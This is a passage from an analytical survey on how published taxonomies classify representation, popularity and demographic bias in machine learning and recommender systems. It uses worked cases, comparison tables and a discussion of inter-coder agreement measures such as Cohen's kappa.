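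Reducing popularity bias can narrow a demographic gap when one group has niche tastes more often than another, as older users do in the earlier example. If a better system raised the rate of useful recommendations for niche tastes from 20% to 35%, the overall rate would be 47% for younger users and 41% for older users, and the gap would fall from 12 points to 6. The gap could remain if the system served older users worse for some other reason, such as having fewer records of what they like.

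## Where published classifications put the three biases

Published classifications usually group biases by one main question, such as where in a system's development a fault arises or whom it harms. The question varies, so representation bias, popularity bias and demographic bias appear in different places in different schemes, and most schemes have no heading for at least one of them.

Suresh and Guttag sort biases by the stage of a system's life cycle at which they arise. The first of their seven categories is historical bias, which exists before anyone collects data. Representation, measurement, aggregation, learning and evaluation bias follow. The last is deployment bias, which arises when people use a model for a problem other than the one its developers built it to solve. For example, a court might use a prediction of future crime to set the length of a sentence.

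Mehrabi and colleagues list 23 biases and place them on the arrows of a feedback loop between data, algorithm and users. Schwartz and colleagues, writing for NIST, sort biases by origin. *Systemic* biases come from institutional rules and practices, *statistical and computational* biases from unrepresentative samples and faulty modelling, and *human* biases from systematic errors in people's thinking.

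ISO/IEC's technical report on bias in AI systems, TR 24027 (2022), has three similar groups. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as human cognitive biases, data biases and biases introduced by engineering decisions.

Two surveys deal only with recommender systems. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, sort seven biases into three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from it, and serving recommendations. (This is a different Chen from the one who split a group's error into variance, bias and noise.) Roy, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, separate biases in the data from biases in the algorithm, then divide the data biases by whether they concern users, items or item providers.

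*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) groups risks by the harm they can do to people. Eticas audits AI systems, and each heading in its taxonomy is a harm that an auditor can test for.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Representation bias | Popularity bias | Demographic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Guttag | stage of the life cycle | one of seven categories | no category | no category |
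| Mehrabi and colleagues | arrow of a feedback loop | one of 23 entries | one of 23 entries | no entry, but a separate list of kinds of discrimination |
| Schwartz and colleagues | origin | statistical, under "selection and sampling" | statistical, under "selection and sampling" | societal bias, under systemic |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027, as Barr and colleagues describe it | origin | data bias, under selection bias | no counterpart named | mostly treated as a question of fairness |
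| Chen and colleagues | stage of the recommender's loop | no category, but "unbalanced data" is a cause | serving stage | "unfairness", serving stage |
| Roy and colleagues | data or algorithm, then users, items or providers | no category, but under-representation is a cause | data bias about items | population bias, a data bias about users |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | harm | a cause, so no category | no category | outcome disparities and representational harm |

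### Sources of harm and kinds of harm

Demographic bias is not one of Suresh and Guttag's seven categories because the categories are sources of harm, and a difference between groups is a result that any of the seven can produce. In Suresh and Guttag's examples, representation bias makes one model miss heart attacks in women, and measurement bias makes another rate women as unsuitable technicians.

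Galdon Clavell and colleagues leave out representation bias for the opposite reason. They treat unrepresentative training data as a cause, and argue that a taxonomy of risks should not mix causes with harms. They complain that existing catalogues list "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity in the development team. An auditor measures outcomes and recommends repairs for their causes.

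They also distinguish a risk from its *mechanisms*, the concrete ways it appears. For example, worse service for some groups is one mechanism of the risk that a system disadvantages protected groups. The terms are hard to separate even in their own account, where unrepresentative data is a cause but "dataset bias" is a mechanism.

Their category "Bias and Fairness" has three sub-groups, each of which needs a different kind of test:

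- *Outcome disparities* are systematic differences in results, service or opportunities. Testing for them takes statistics and demographic data.
- *Representational harm* has the meaning explained earlier. Auditors have to examine the content and consult the communities concerned.
- *Dynamic and systemic bias* includes feedback loops and changes over time, which auditors can find only by monitoring the system.

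Demographic bias therefore falls under several headings. The first two sub-groups are kinds of harm, and the third describes how a harm develops. For example, if a lender's software learns from its own rejections and so rejects more applicants from a minority each year, the case is both an outcome disparity and a dynamic bias.

Popularity bias has no sub-group of its own. The closest sub-group is dynamic bias, because it involves feedback loops, but a system can favour popular items without a feedback loop. A recommender that neglects obscure films would belong in the category only if the neglect counts as unfair to someone, such as the films' makers.

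Suresh and Guttag's rule for fitting other people's terms into their scheme is to ask at which stage the problem appears. For example, they count the prejudices of people who label data as measurement bias. By this rule, popularity bias would fall into at least three categories. It is representation bias if the system has too few ratings of niche films to recommend them well, learning bias if the algorithm exaggerates an existing skew, and evaluation bias if a test on stored data gives the system a higher score for recommending popular films to everyone.

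*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) compares the seven categories of Suresh and Guttag with the seven of Chen and colleagues, then builds its own taxonomy on representation, historical, measurement and evaluation bias, which it treats as the most relevant to feedback loops. This taxonomy has no category for popularity bias, although that is the usual example of a bias that recommender feedback loops can amplify.

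### Lists that came before their headings

Suresh and Guttag started from the machine learning life cycle and named what can go wrong at each stage. Mehrabi and colleagues instead collected definitions from earlier papers, including Suresh and Guttag's, and then grouped them. This is why their list has separate entries for representation bias, sampling bias and population bias, although the three overlap heavily.

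In "A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning", Mehrabi et al. draw a loop of arrows connecting data, algorithms and users. They put each bias on the arrow where they thought it had the most effect, and warn that the definitions are "intertwined". Popularity bias, for example, affects every stage of the loop when feedback strengthens it, so assigning it to one arrow is a judgement about where it matters most.

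Barr and colleagues use an adapted version of this loop, with representation bias on the arrow from data to model and popularity bias on the arrow from algorithm to users. But they explain popularity bias by saying that exposure makes an item more popular. That happens when users respond, which belongs to the next arrow.

As Barr and colleagues describe the ISO/IEC scheme, human cognitive biases lead to biases in data and in engineering decisions, and the influence runs only in that direction. The scheme therefore has no obvious place for a bias that reinforces itself through its own results, such as popularity bias. Barr and colleagues name an ISO/IEC counterpart for every other bias on the first two arrows of their loop, but none for popularity bias.

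Even biases that appear in both schemes can be grouped differently. Evaluation bias comes from a fault in the benchmark's data, so the ISO/IEC report classes it as a data bias. It also misleads developers when they choose a model, so the loop groups it with the algorithm.

Mehrabi and colleagues largely leave differences between groups of people out of their list of biases and discuss them under six kinds of discrimination. One is *indirect discrimination*, as when a lender uses postal codes that correlate with race. The ISO/IEC report makes a similar separation. According to Barr and colleagues, standards bodies treat unjust outcomes for groups as a matter of fairness, to avoid confusing them with the distinctions a model must make to work. Yet the report defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", which covers both demographic differences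 and a recommender's tendency to favor popular items.

Schwartz and colleagues list twelve biases under "selection and sampling", among them representation, popularity, population, measurement and evaluation bias. This fits their definition of popularity bias as a form of selection bias. However, they also define *activity bias*, which arises when a platform learns mainly from its most active users, as a type of selection bias, but list it under "use and interpretation". They list feedback loop bias there too, separately from popularity bias, which feedback loops often strengthen.

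The NIST scheme splits up demographic bias. The systemic group includes *societal bias*, which is prejudice for or against people because of race, gender, age or a similar characteristic. The statistical group includes population bias, which covers a demographic skew in the data. A difference in error rates has no entry of its own. The closest is *uncertainty bias*, in which software favours groups with more data because its predictions about them are less uncertain. This entry also comes close to covering the case of the pregnant 5%, which NIST's definition of representation bias leaves out.

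Systemic and statistical biases are hard to separate even within the document itself. Its example of systemic bias is software that guesses gender from faces and often mistakes young boys for girls and older women for men. It attributes these errors partly to training data that may come from a limited or unrepresentative sample, which is a statistical bias in the same scheme.

### Population bias

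*Population bias* might seem to be where representation bias and demographic bias meet, but researchers use the term for two different things.

Mehrabi and colleagues define population bias as a mismatch between the people in a data set or on a platform and the target population. Their example is that women are more likely to use Pinterest and men more likely to use Reddit, so data from either site would misrepresent the public. Schwartz and colleagues define it almost identically. *A Comparative Analysis of Bias Amplification in Graph Neural Network Approaches* (2023) describes a 2021 scheme by Ashokan and Haas that also classes population bias as a fault of data, under the heading "data generation" with historical, representation, measurement and sampling bias.

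Roy and colleagues begin with the same meaning, a distortion in the data compared with the target population. They then restate it as a system treating users or service providers differently because of their demographic information, and add that this is also called demographic bias. In their table, gender, age, culture and personality bias all derive from population bias.

Population bias can be present in one sense and absent in the other. Suppose a company wants to learn the musical tastes of a country where half the people are women, and takes its data from a forum where 80% of the users are men. The data have population bias in the first sense. But if the forum has 50,000 posts by women, a model may predict women's tastes as well as men's and treat both groups alike, in which case there is no population bias in the second sense. If the company instead recruits equal numbers of men and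 women but trains the model on ratings that undervalue women's choices, the sample matches the population but the model still treats women differently.

Population bias in the first sense also differs from representation bias. Suresh and Guttag count representation bias only when the model fails, but the forum's data misrepresent the country whether or not it does. Population bias in this sense also need not be demographic, because Mehrabi and colleagues include any user characteristic. A sample with too many people who stay up late would qualify.

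Roy and colleagues classify population bias as a bias about users and popularity bias as a bias about items, which works well for films and shoppers. They also state that bias is inversely proportional to the size of the data, but this cannot hold for both biases. More records can reduce errors about a small group of users, but they may not stop a system from favouring popular items.

Chen and colleagues avoid part of this confusion by using separate terms. Some researchers use "popularity bias" to mean that popular items are more likely to be seen, and so more likely to enter the data. Chen and colleagues call that *exposure bias* and place it at the data collection stage. They keep "popularity bias" for results in which popular items appear even more often than their popularity warrants, which is the strict definition discussed earlier.

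They use a different reference distribution for the data. They call data biased when their distribution differs from that of an ideal test, and say researchers often assume an ideal test would give every pairing of user and item equal weight. Each film in the five-film catalogue would then supply 20% of the data. A log in which one film supplies 60% departs from this ideal even if it records everyone's viewing correctly. So in their scheme the same catalogue can have a data bias at one stage and no popularity bias at a later one.

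### A recommender that rarely suggests women musicians

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 musicians on a streaming service are women, but only 10% of its recommendations go to women's music. By demographic parity, women would get 30%. The shortfall is plain, but it could have at least three causes:

1. The service has so few recorded plays of most women's music that its software cannot tell who would like it.
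2. It has ample plays of everyone's music, but its software favours hits, and men recorded most of the hits.
3. Its software learns from quality ratings by staff, who mark women's music down.

The schemes would classify the three versions as follows:

| Scheme | Too few plays | Favours hits | Unfair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Guttag | representation bias | learning bias | measurement bias |
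| Mehrabi and colleagues | representation bias | popularity bias | measurement bias |
| Schwartz and colleagues | selection and sampling | selection and sampling | selection and sampling, plus human bias |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | data bias | probably engineering decisions | human cognitive bias that leads to data bias |
| Chen and colleagues | unfairness | unfairness and popularity bias | unfairness |
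| Roy and colleagues | population bias | population bias and popularity bias | population bias |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | outcome disparity | outcome disparity | outcome disparity |

A researcher would count these three services as one case each of three different biases using Suresh and Guttag's categories, but as three cases of one harm using the Eticas headings.

Suresh and Guttag's categories are the most useful for choosing a repair. Suresh and Guttag describe the machine learning process as a chain of functions, in which *s* draws the sample, *r* and *t* turn what the developer cares about into recorded features and labels, and *f* makes the prediction. Collecting more plays of women's music changes *s*, which should help the service with too few plays. It won't help the service with unfair ratings, because every new song passes through the same faulty *t*. The service that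 favours hits needs to train *f* differently, for example with a different objective.

However, Suresh and Guttag's categories are "not mutually exclusive", and the case can easily fit more than one. If men recorded most of the hits because radio stations neglected women for decades, the second service also has historical bias. They suggest that deliberately uneven sampling can sometimes counter historical bias, so giving women's music extra weight in the data might help there too, even though the problem isn't a shortage of plays.

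The NIST categories give less guidance, because all three versions fall in the same category but need different fixes. A developer would have to look at the individual entries, which list representation, popularity and measurement bias separately.

The service that favours hits falls under two headings in Chen and colleagues' classification, popularity bias and unfairness. Both have the same stage and the same stated cause, "algorithm and unbalanced data". Chen and colleagues cite a similar case, book recommenders that prefer male authors, as unfairness. Both headings include methods that change how the model is trained, such as adding a penalty to the objective. Only unfairness includes rebalancing, which evens out the groups in the data or the recommendations, so a developer who looked only under popularity bias would miss it.

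Roy and colleagues' survey supports classifying the musicians' case as either a bias about people or a bias about items. They count artists as service providers, and their written definition of population bias covers service providers, so the table above labels the case population bias. But their own summary table classes population bias as a bias about users, and the musicians are not the users here, so a reader relying on that table would put the case under a bias about items. Elsewhere they link unfair treatment of providers to popularity bias, exposure bias and several others, but not to population bias.

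An Eticas auditor needs only the musicians' gender and the number of recommendations each receives to record an outcome disparity. The mechanism would be an uneven allocation of opportunity. The auditor could also record representational harm, which includes erasure, and dynamic bias if women's share of recommendations fell each time the service retrained its software. They could report the shortfall without knowing its cause, but the service would have to find the cause before choosing whether to collect more plays, change the objective or replace the ratings.

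## Whether the three can be separate categories in one classification

Representation bias, popularity bias and demographic bias can be exclusive categories only if no system can have two of them at once. Each may be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. If all eight can occur, none of the biases implies or rules out another.

### Eight cases

The verdicts below use Suresh and Guttag's definition of representation bias, which requires both that the data contain too few examples of part of the population and that the model works badly for that part. A system has popularity bias here if popular items make up a larger share of its recommendations than of past choices. It has demographic bias if its accuracy or its decisions differ between demographic groups. The last column gives a change of definition or comparison that would alter a verdict.

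| Case | Representation | Popularity | Demographic | What would change a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe site has ample data on every dish and suggests each as often as people cook it, equally well for all groups | no | no | no | counting any emphasis on popular items as popularity bias |
| A wildlife camera's model learned from few night pictures and misses animals at night | yes | no | no | requiring uneven sampling, if the pictures are a random sample |
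| A shop has ample data on every screw, but a best-seller with 30% of sales gets 60% of the recommendations | no | yes | no | requiring harm, if nobody is worse off |
| A hiring model has ample data on women, but raters marked them down | no | no | yes | counting only differences in accuracy, measured against the raters' scores |
| A shop has too few sales of its rare screws to tell who needs them, and recommends the best-seller instead | yes | yes | no | requiring uneven sampling, if the log holds every sale |
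| A model learned from few heart attacks in women and misses more of them | yes | no | yes | requiring uneven sampling, if the records are a random sample |
| A complete citation database, in which women are cited less, ranks scholars by citations | no | yes | yes | comparing women only with equally cited men |
| A music service has too few plays of most women's songs to match them with listeners, and plays hits, mostly by men, instead | yes | yes | yes | counting only listeners as the people affected |

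The citation ranking meets the strict definition of popularity bias because a ranking gives its top places to a few people. In the earlier field of 1,000 scholars, the 100 most cited had 53% of the citations and got every place on the website.

The three biases can be present or absent in all eight combinations, four of which involve more than one bias. They are therefore logically independent, but they may still often occur together. For example, a shortage of data about a group makes worse results for that group more likely.

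Changing a definition usually moves a case from one combination of biases to another without making any combination impossible. The exception is Raumanns and colleagues' definition of representation bias as demographic bias. Under that definition, the wildlife camera no longer has representation bias, no case can have representation bias alone, and at most two separate categories remain.

### Each bias on its own

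The independence test depends most on the cases with a single bias, and real systems come close to all three of them.

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) examined cameras where a model did worse after further training on the camera's own pictures. At six of them, performance fell by more than 10% because of a large mismatch between the training and test pictures. For example, the training pictures might be mostly taken by day and the test pictures mostly by night.

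A small share of night pictures doesn't always make night the harder case, though. *ShadowWolf* (Dede and Förster, 2025) collected 90,750 pictures at two wolf enclosures, only 12% of them at night. Its detector still had a higher F1 score on night pictures (0.83) than on day pictures (0.65). F1 combines how many wolves the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The camera's infrared lamp reaches only about 15 metres, so the night pictures contain no distant wolves for the detector to miss. The share of night pictures may have been different among the 1,987 used for training. Even so, the example supports the earlier point that a low count alone doesn't establish representation bias.

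Software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, are a similar case to the over-recommended screw. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on writing Python programs. For 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use the popular library NumPy, at least one answer did. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across hundreds of tasks, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged needless use, and a program can differ from the reference solution without being worse. A shortage of data about the alternatives may also play a part. But the models often recommended one technology when asked for advice and used another in their code, so this shortage is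 unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Demographic bias can occur without any learning from data. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically in 2020. The boards were slow to hire teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z started two weeks late, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. The list of pupils was complete, and popularity did not affect the assignments.

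*Who Gets Cited?* gives an example of learned bias. In its experiment with invented authors, GPT-4o chose papers by men more often than their share of the list would predict, even when men were in the minority.

### Arguments against separate categories

The three terms do not divide biases by a single criterion, so one fault can fit more than one of them. The heart-attack model's only fault is too few records of women, but it has both representation bias and demographic bias.

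People can agree on how to label such cases without having a rule for them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures in the evaluation of AI systems into six classes, some of which are mechanisms and others consequences. Two incidents involving invented legal advice or citations fit both model hallucination, a mechanism, and legal liability, a consequence. The author and an outside engineer both chose legal liability, and they agreed on all 20 incidents that both labelled. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous. But two people who share a habit of labelling by consequence will agree without any rule, and another pair could just as consistently choose the mechanism.

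Overlap also affects counting. The seven faulty cases in the table have 12 labels, four of each kind, so adding up the labels gives 12 failures instead of seven. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list related counting problems as unsolved, including whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that many organisations use. They also ask whether a classification of incidents can have exclusive classes that cover everything without becoming too coarse to be useful. Merging the three biases into a single class called "biased system" would remove the overlap, but the class would be nearly useless because it would no longer show which bias was involved.

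A further argument is that people who apply such labels often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* has a similar scale. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones from about 0.67.

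In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations responded to AI incidents. Their overall agreement (κ) was 0.76, but it was 0.17 for one subcategory, protections against conflicts of interest. In *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harm to disabled people, annotators agreed least on pity (κ = 0.09) and erasure (κ = 0.18), and most on physical harm and stereotyping.

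Neither study coded the three biases, so the evidence against separating them is indirect. A low κ for a single category can also be misleading. If two coders each give a rare label to 5 of 100 cases but only one case gets it from both, they agree on 92 cases, including 91 where neither used the label, yet κ is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. The contrast between physical harm and erasure is still plausible, since coders can usually recognise an injury from a description but have to interpret whether a text erases a group.

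### Arguments for separate categories

Each of the three biases takes different information to detect. To find representation bias, a team has to count the records from each part of the population and test the model on each part. To find popularity bias, it needs to know how popular each item is and how often the system recommends it. A shop can measure how much its system favors the best-selling screw without knowing anything about its customers. Finding demographic bias requires data on which group people belong to.

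Surveys of recommender systems reflect this difference. In *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that researchers test language models for demographic bias by changing a user's gender or age in the prompt and comparing the two lists of recommendations. They warn that different lists need not be unfair, since groups may have different tastes, so some researchers compare how useful the lists are to each group. Tests of fairness to items instead measure how concentrated the recommendations are, for example with the Gini index, or what share of long-tail items is recommended at all. A good result on one kind of test is not evidence of a good result on the other.

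The remedies also differ, though less neatly. The remedy for representation bias is more data on the neglected part, and the remedy for popularity bias is usually a change in what the system optimises. Demographic bias has no remedy of its own, as the heart-attack and hiring models illustrate. The first two categories are therefore useful for choosing a remedy, while a finding of demographic bias is mainly a reason to look for a cause.

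Suresh and Guttag accept overlap between their categories because treating sources of harm as distinct makes them "less confusing and easier to tackle". This supports using separate names, but their categories overlap mainly when a system has problems at more than one stage of its life cycle, whereas the three biases also overlap when there is only one problem.

Sidhu and colleagues give a better argument for keeping all three. They distinguish classifications that record why an incident happened from those that record what harm it did, and see no need to choose between them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, hosts several classifications because its founders assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. By this argument, one record can include all three biases as long as nobody has to pick only one.

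### Several labels per case

The simplest fix is to let coders give each case every label that applies. The eight cases then get eight different sets of labels, from none for the recipe site to all three for the music service. Each bias appears in 50% of the cases, so the percentages add up to 150%, which is fine as long as readers know that a case can have several labels.

If the recipe site has no labels, a reader can't tell whether someone tested it and found none of the three biases or nobody tested it. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) addresses part of this problem by marking each label as "known" or "potential". It labels 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database and marks 51% of the labels as only potential. A scheme for the three biases would need at least one more value, for "tested and absent".

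Giving a system several labels also doesn't show how its biases are connected. In the music service, a shortage of plays makes the software fall back on hits, and because men recorded most of the hits, women's songs are recommended less often. A second service could have the same three labels for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of data on jazz, a preference for hits and worse recommendations for older listeners. Collecting more plays of women's songs would help the first service but not the second.

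### Rules between labels

Rules can restrict which labels appear together. In *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (September 2026), Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez labelled 784 short Python programs written by language models. For each program they recorded whether it mentions a protected attribute, whether it treats someone favourably or unfavourably, and which of six types of bias it shows.

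Their rules limit three of the types:

- *Threshold bias* requires the program to compare something with a cut-off.
- *Proxy bias*, in which a neutral-looking feature stands in for a protected one, applies only if the program mentions no protected attribute.
- *Representational bias* requires a favourable outcome that the program gives to one group and denies to others.

For example, one program makes people team leaders only if their gender is "male". Under these rules, it can have representational bias but not proxy bias, because it uses gender directly, or threshold bias, because it has no cut-off. Representational bias in this sense is therefore much closer to demographic bias than to a shortage of data. The rules are also slightly inconsistent, because the text limits representational bias to protected attributes, but the list of standard explanations includes a version for other attributes.

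The rules allow a program to have more than one label, and the 784 programs have 1,861 labels, about 2.4 each. All 784 have the label for biased names or comments, so that label can't distinguish between them. Basha and colleagues dropped types that can't be identified from a single program, including measurement bias and bias in what a model optimises.

The two annotators reached consensus on about 98% of the labels after five practice rounds of about 30 programs each. Basha and colleagues caution that this is not a formal measure of reliability, since it reflects calibration and discussion. Proxy bias was the hardest type for a model to detect. Only five programs had it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found one of them while wrongly flagging more than 35 others. Identifying proxy bias requires knowing whether a feature such as occupation stands in for a protected one, which is often impossible to tell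 from the code alone.

Rules that make one bias exclude another are of little use here, because all eight combinations of the three biases can occur. For example, a rule that representation bias excludes popularity bias would misclassify the shop with rare screws. Rules about evidence are more useful. A scheme could require a measured failure on the neglected part of the population for representation bias, a stated reference distribution for popularity bias, and a named attribute for demographic bias, just as a cut-off is required for threshold bias.

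A priority rule would go further and give each case a single label. One researcher might label the shortage of data if there is one, then a preference for popular items, then a difference between groups. Another might use the opposite order. They would count the eight cases as follows:

| Order of priority | Representation | Popularity | Demographic | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| representation, popularity, demographic | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
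| demographic, popularity, representation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The first researcher would conclude that a shortage of data is the most common problem, and the second would conclude that differences between groups are. Both would be describing the same systems, so their conclusions would differ only because of their priority rules. A priority rule can still be useful for sending each case to one team, as long as nobody treats the counts as evidence of how common each problem is.

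### Independent axes

Another repair is a faceted classification. Two published schemes take this form, with different questions.

Ma and colleagues classify research on language models as recommenders by mechanism and by fairness target. The four mechanisms are social and attribute bias, linguistic and knowledge bias, data and propensity bias (which includes skewed popularity and uneven records), and system and optimisation bias. The fairness target is users, items and their providers, or both sides.

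These axes aren't fully independent. Ma and colleagues define social and attribute bias by whether recommendations vary with attributes such as gender, which is a difference in results more than a mechanism. This puts demographic bias on both axes, since fairness to users is mainly about demographic groups. Popularity bias is also on both axes, because it is a skew in the data and the main concern of fairness to items. Ma and colleagues assign each study to one primary cell, but at least three studies appear in two cells of their table.

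Stinson separates responsibility for a bias from its location, which can be the choice of problem, data collection, algorithm design, model building or use. Responsibility ranges from deliberate discrimination through recklessness and negligence to accident. Recklessness means knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence means being unaware of a risk one should have known about. Knowing that a bias is in the data doesn't show whether the people who collected the data acted badly.

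Stinson developed the axes because Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 classification could not place cases such as Street Bump in a single category. That classification distinguishes biases that existed before the system, biases due to technical limits, and biases that emerge in use. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them so that a city could repair its roads. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they sent more reports. This bias could fit any of the three categories. On Stinson's axes, it is an accidental bias located in data collection.

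The eight cases fit the two schemes as follows. Responsibility is missing because the cases don't specify what the developers knew or intended.

| Case | Ma and colleagues: mechanism and target | Stinson: location |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | none | none |
| Wildlife camera | no suitable target | data collection |
| Over-recommended screw | system and optimisation, items | algorithm design |
| Hiring model | social and attribute, providers | data collection |
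| Rare screws | data and propensity, items | data collection |
| Heart-attack model | no suitable target | data collection |
| Citation ranking | data and propensity, providers | algorithm design |
| Music service | data and propensity, providers | data collection |

Neither scheme separates the three biases. Ma and colleagues' scheme counts items and their providers as one target, so the shop with rare screws, the citation ranking and the music service share a cell, even though only some of them involve demographic bias. The wildlife camera and the heart-attack model don't fit in that scheme because they aren't recommenders. Stinson's location axis puts five cases under data collection, whether the data lack examples or have unfair labels. Stinson's scheme can record who is to blame for a bias but not whom it harms.

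Stinson also traces popularity bias both to the design of the algorithm and to the resulting selection bias in the ratings. So even a classification with a separate axis for where a bias arises has to put popularity bias in two places or choose one.

Axes that keep the three biases apart would have to use the questions behind their names:

| Case | Source of the fault | What the system does | Groups affected differently |
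|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | none | recommends in proportion | none |
| Wildlife camera | too few night pictures | misses animals at night | none |
| Over-recommended screw | what the system optimises | favours the best-seller | none |
| Hiring model | unfair ratings | rejects suitable women | women and men |
| Rare screws | too few sales records | favours the best-seller | none |
| Heart-attack model | too few records of women | misses heart attacks | women and men |
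| Citation ranking | use of citations as the criterion | favours the most cited | women and men |
| Music service | too few plays | favours hits | women and men |

Here popularity bias is in the second column and demographic bias is in the third. Representation bias spans two columns because it covers both the shortage of data and the model's failure. Unlike three yes-or-no labels, this classification records a cause as well as an effect for the hiring model and the citation ranking. A developer can use the first column to look for a remedy, and a regulator can start with the third.

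### What axes cost

Each axis adds a decision to every case. If two coders agree on 90% of cases on each of three axes, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all three axes in only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of the classifications in the AI Incident Database to all of its incidents. Pittaras and McGregor used experts with doctorate-level training to classify 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time.

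In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children. They gave each incident one code for harm to the child, one for harm to a wider population and one for the main failure. In 112 incidents (8.4%), the reports were not detailed enough to code the harm to the child.

Jiao and colleagues had two coders label the incidents separately, then checked their agreement on a random 150. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, so failures were somewhat harder to code. They treat every finding that depends on the failure codes as provisional.

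Allowing only one failure per incident also loses information. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the case as a reliability failure. They noted that no person had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but they didn't count this contributing failure, which may have been easier to fix.

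A classification with many axes also has cells that nobody can fill. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, started from a general classification of 702 cells, made from 13 social domains, 9 forms of bias and 6 stages at which bias emerges. They call such a scheme useful as a map but "useless as a measurement plan". For a planned test of language models in Iraq, they reduced it to three domains and five forms, or 15 cells, and closed four of those.

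They closed cells where the test itself would be faulty. For instance, to test whether a model relies on stereotypes about religious communities, they would have had to write a sectarian stereotype into the test as the expected error. They published the reason for closing each cell and what would allow them to reopen it. This is a sensible practice for other schemes to follow, though the test has not yet been run on any language model.

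An empty cell can also mean that the data are unavailable. Ma and colleagues found 13 studies of social bias towards users and none that mainly examined social bias towards items and providers. They attribute this to researchers rarely having data on the protected attributes of authors, musicians or sellers. The hiring model falls in that empty cell, so a reader who took the lack of studies as evidence that the problem is rare would overlook this case.

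Classifying the eight cases on the three axes has the same difficulty in the first column, the source of the fault. Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 3.78 possible technical causes to each AI incident, noting that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. Stinson's responsibility axis needs even more inside knowledge, because it depends on what people knew and intended.

Two shops could recommend their best-selling screw equally often for different reasons. One needs a different objective for its recommender and the other needs more sales records, but only someone with access to the logs could tell which is which. Someone classifying the two cases without the logs would have to record the source of the fault as "unknown" for both.
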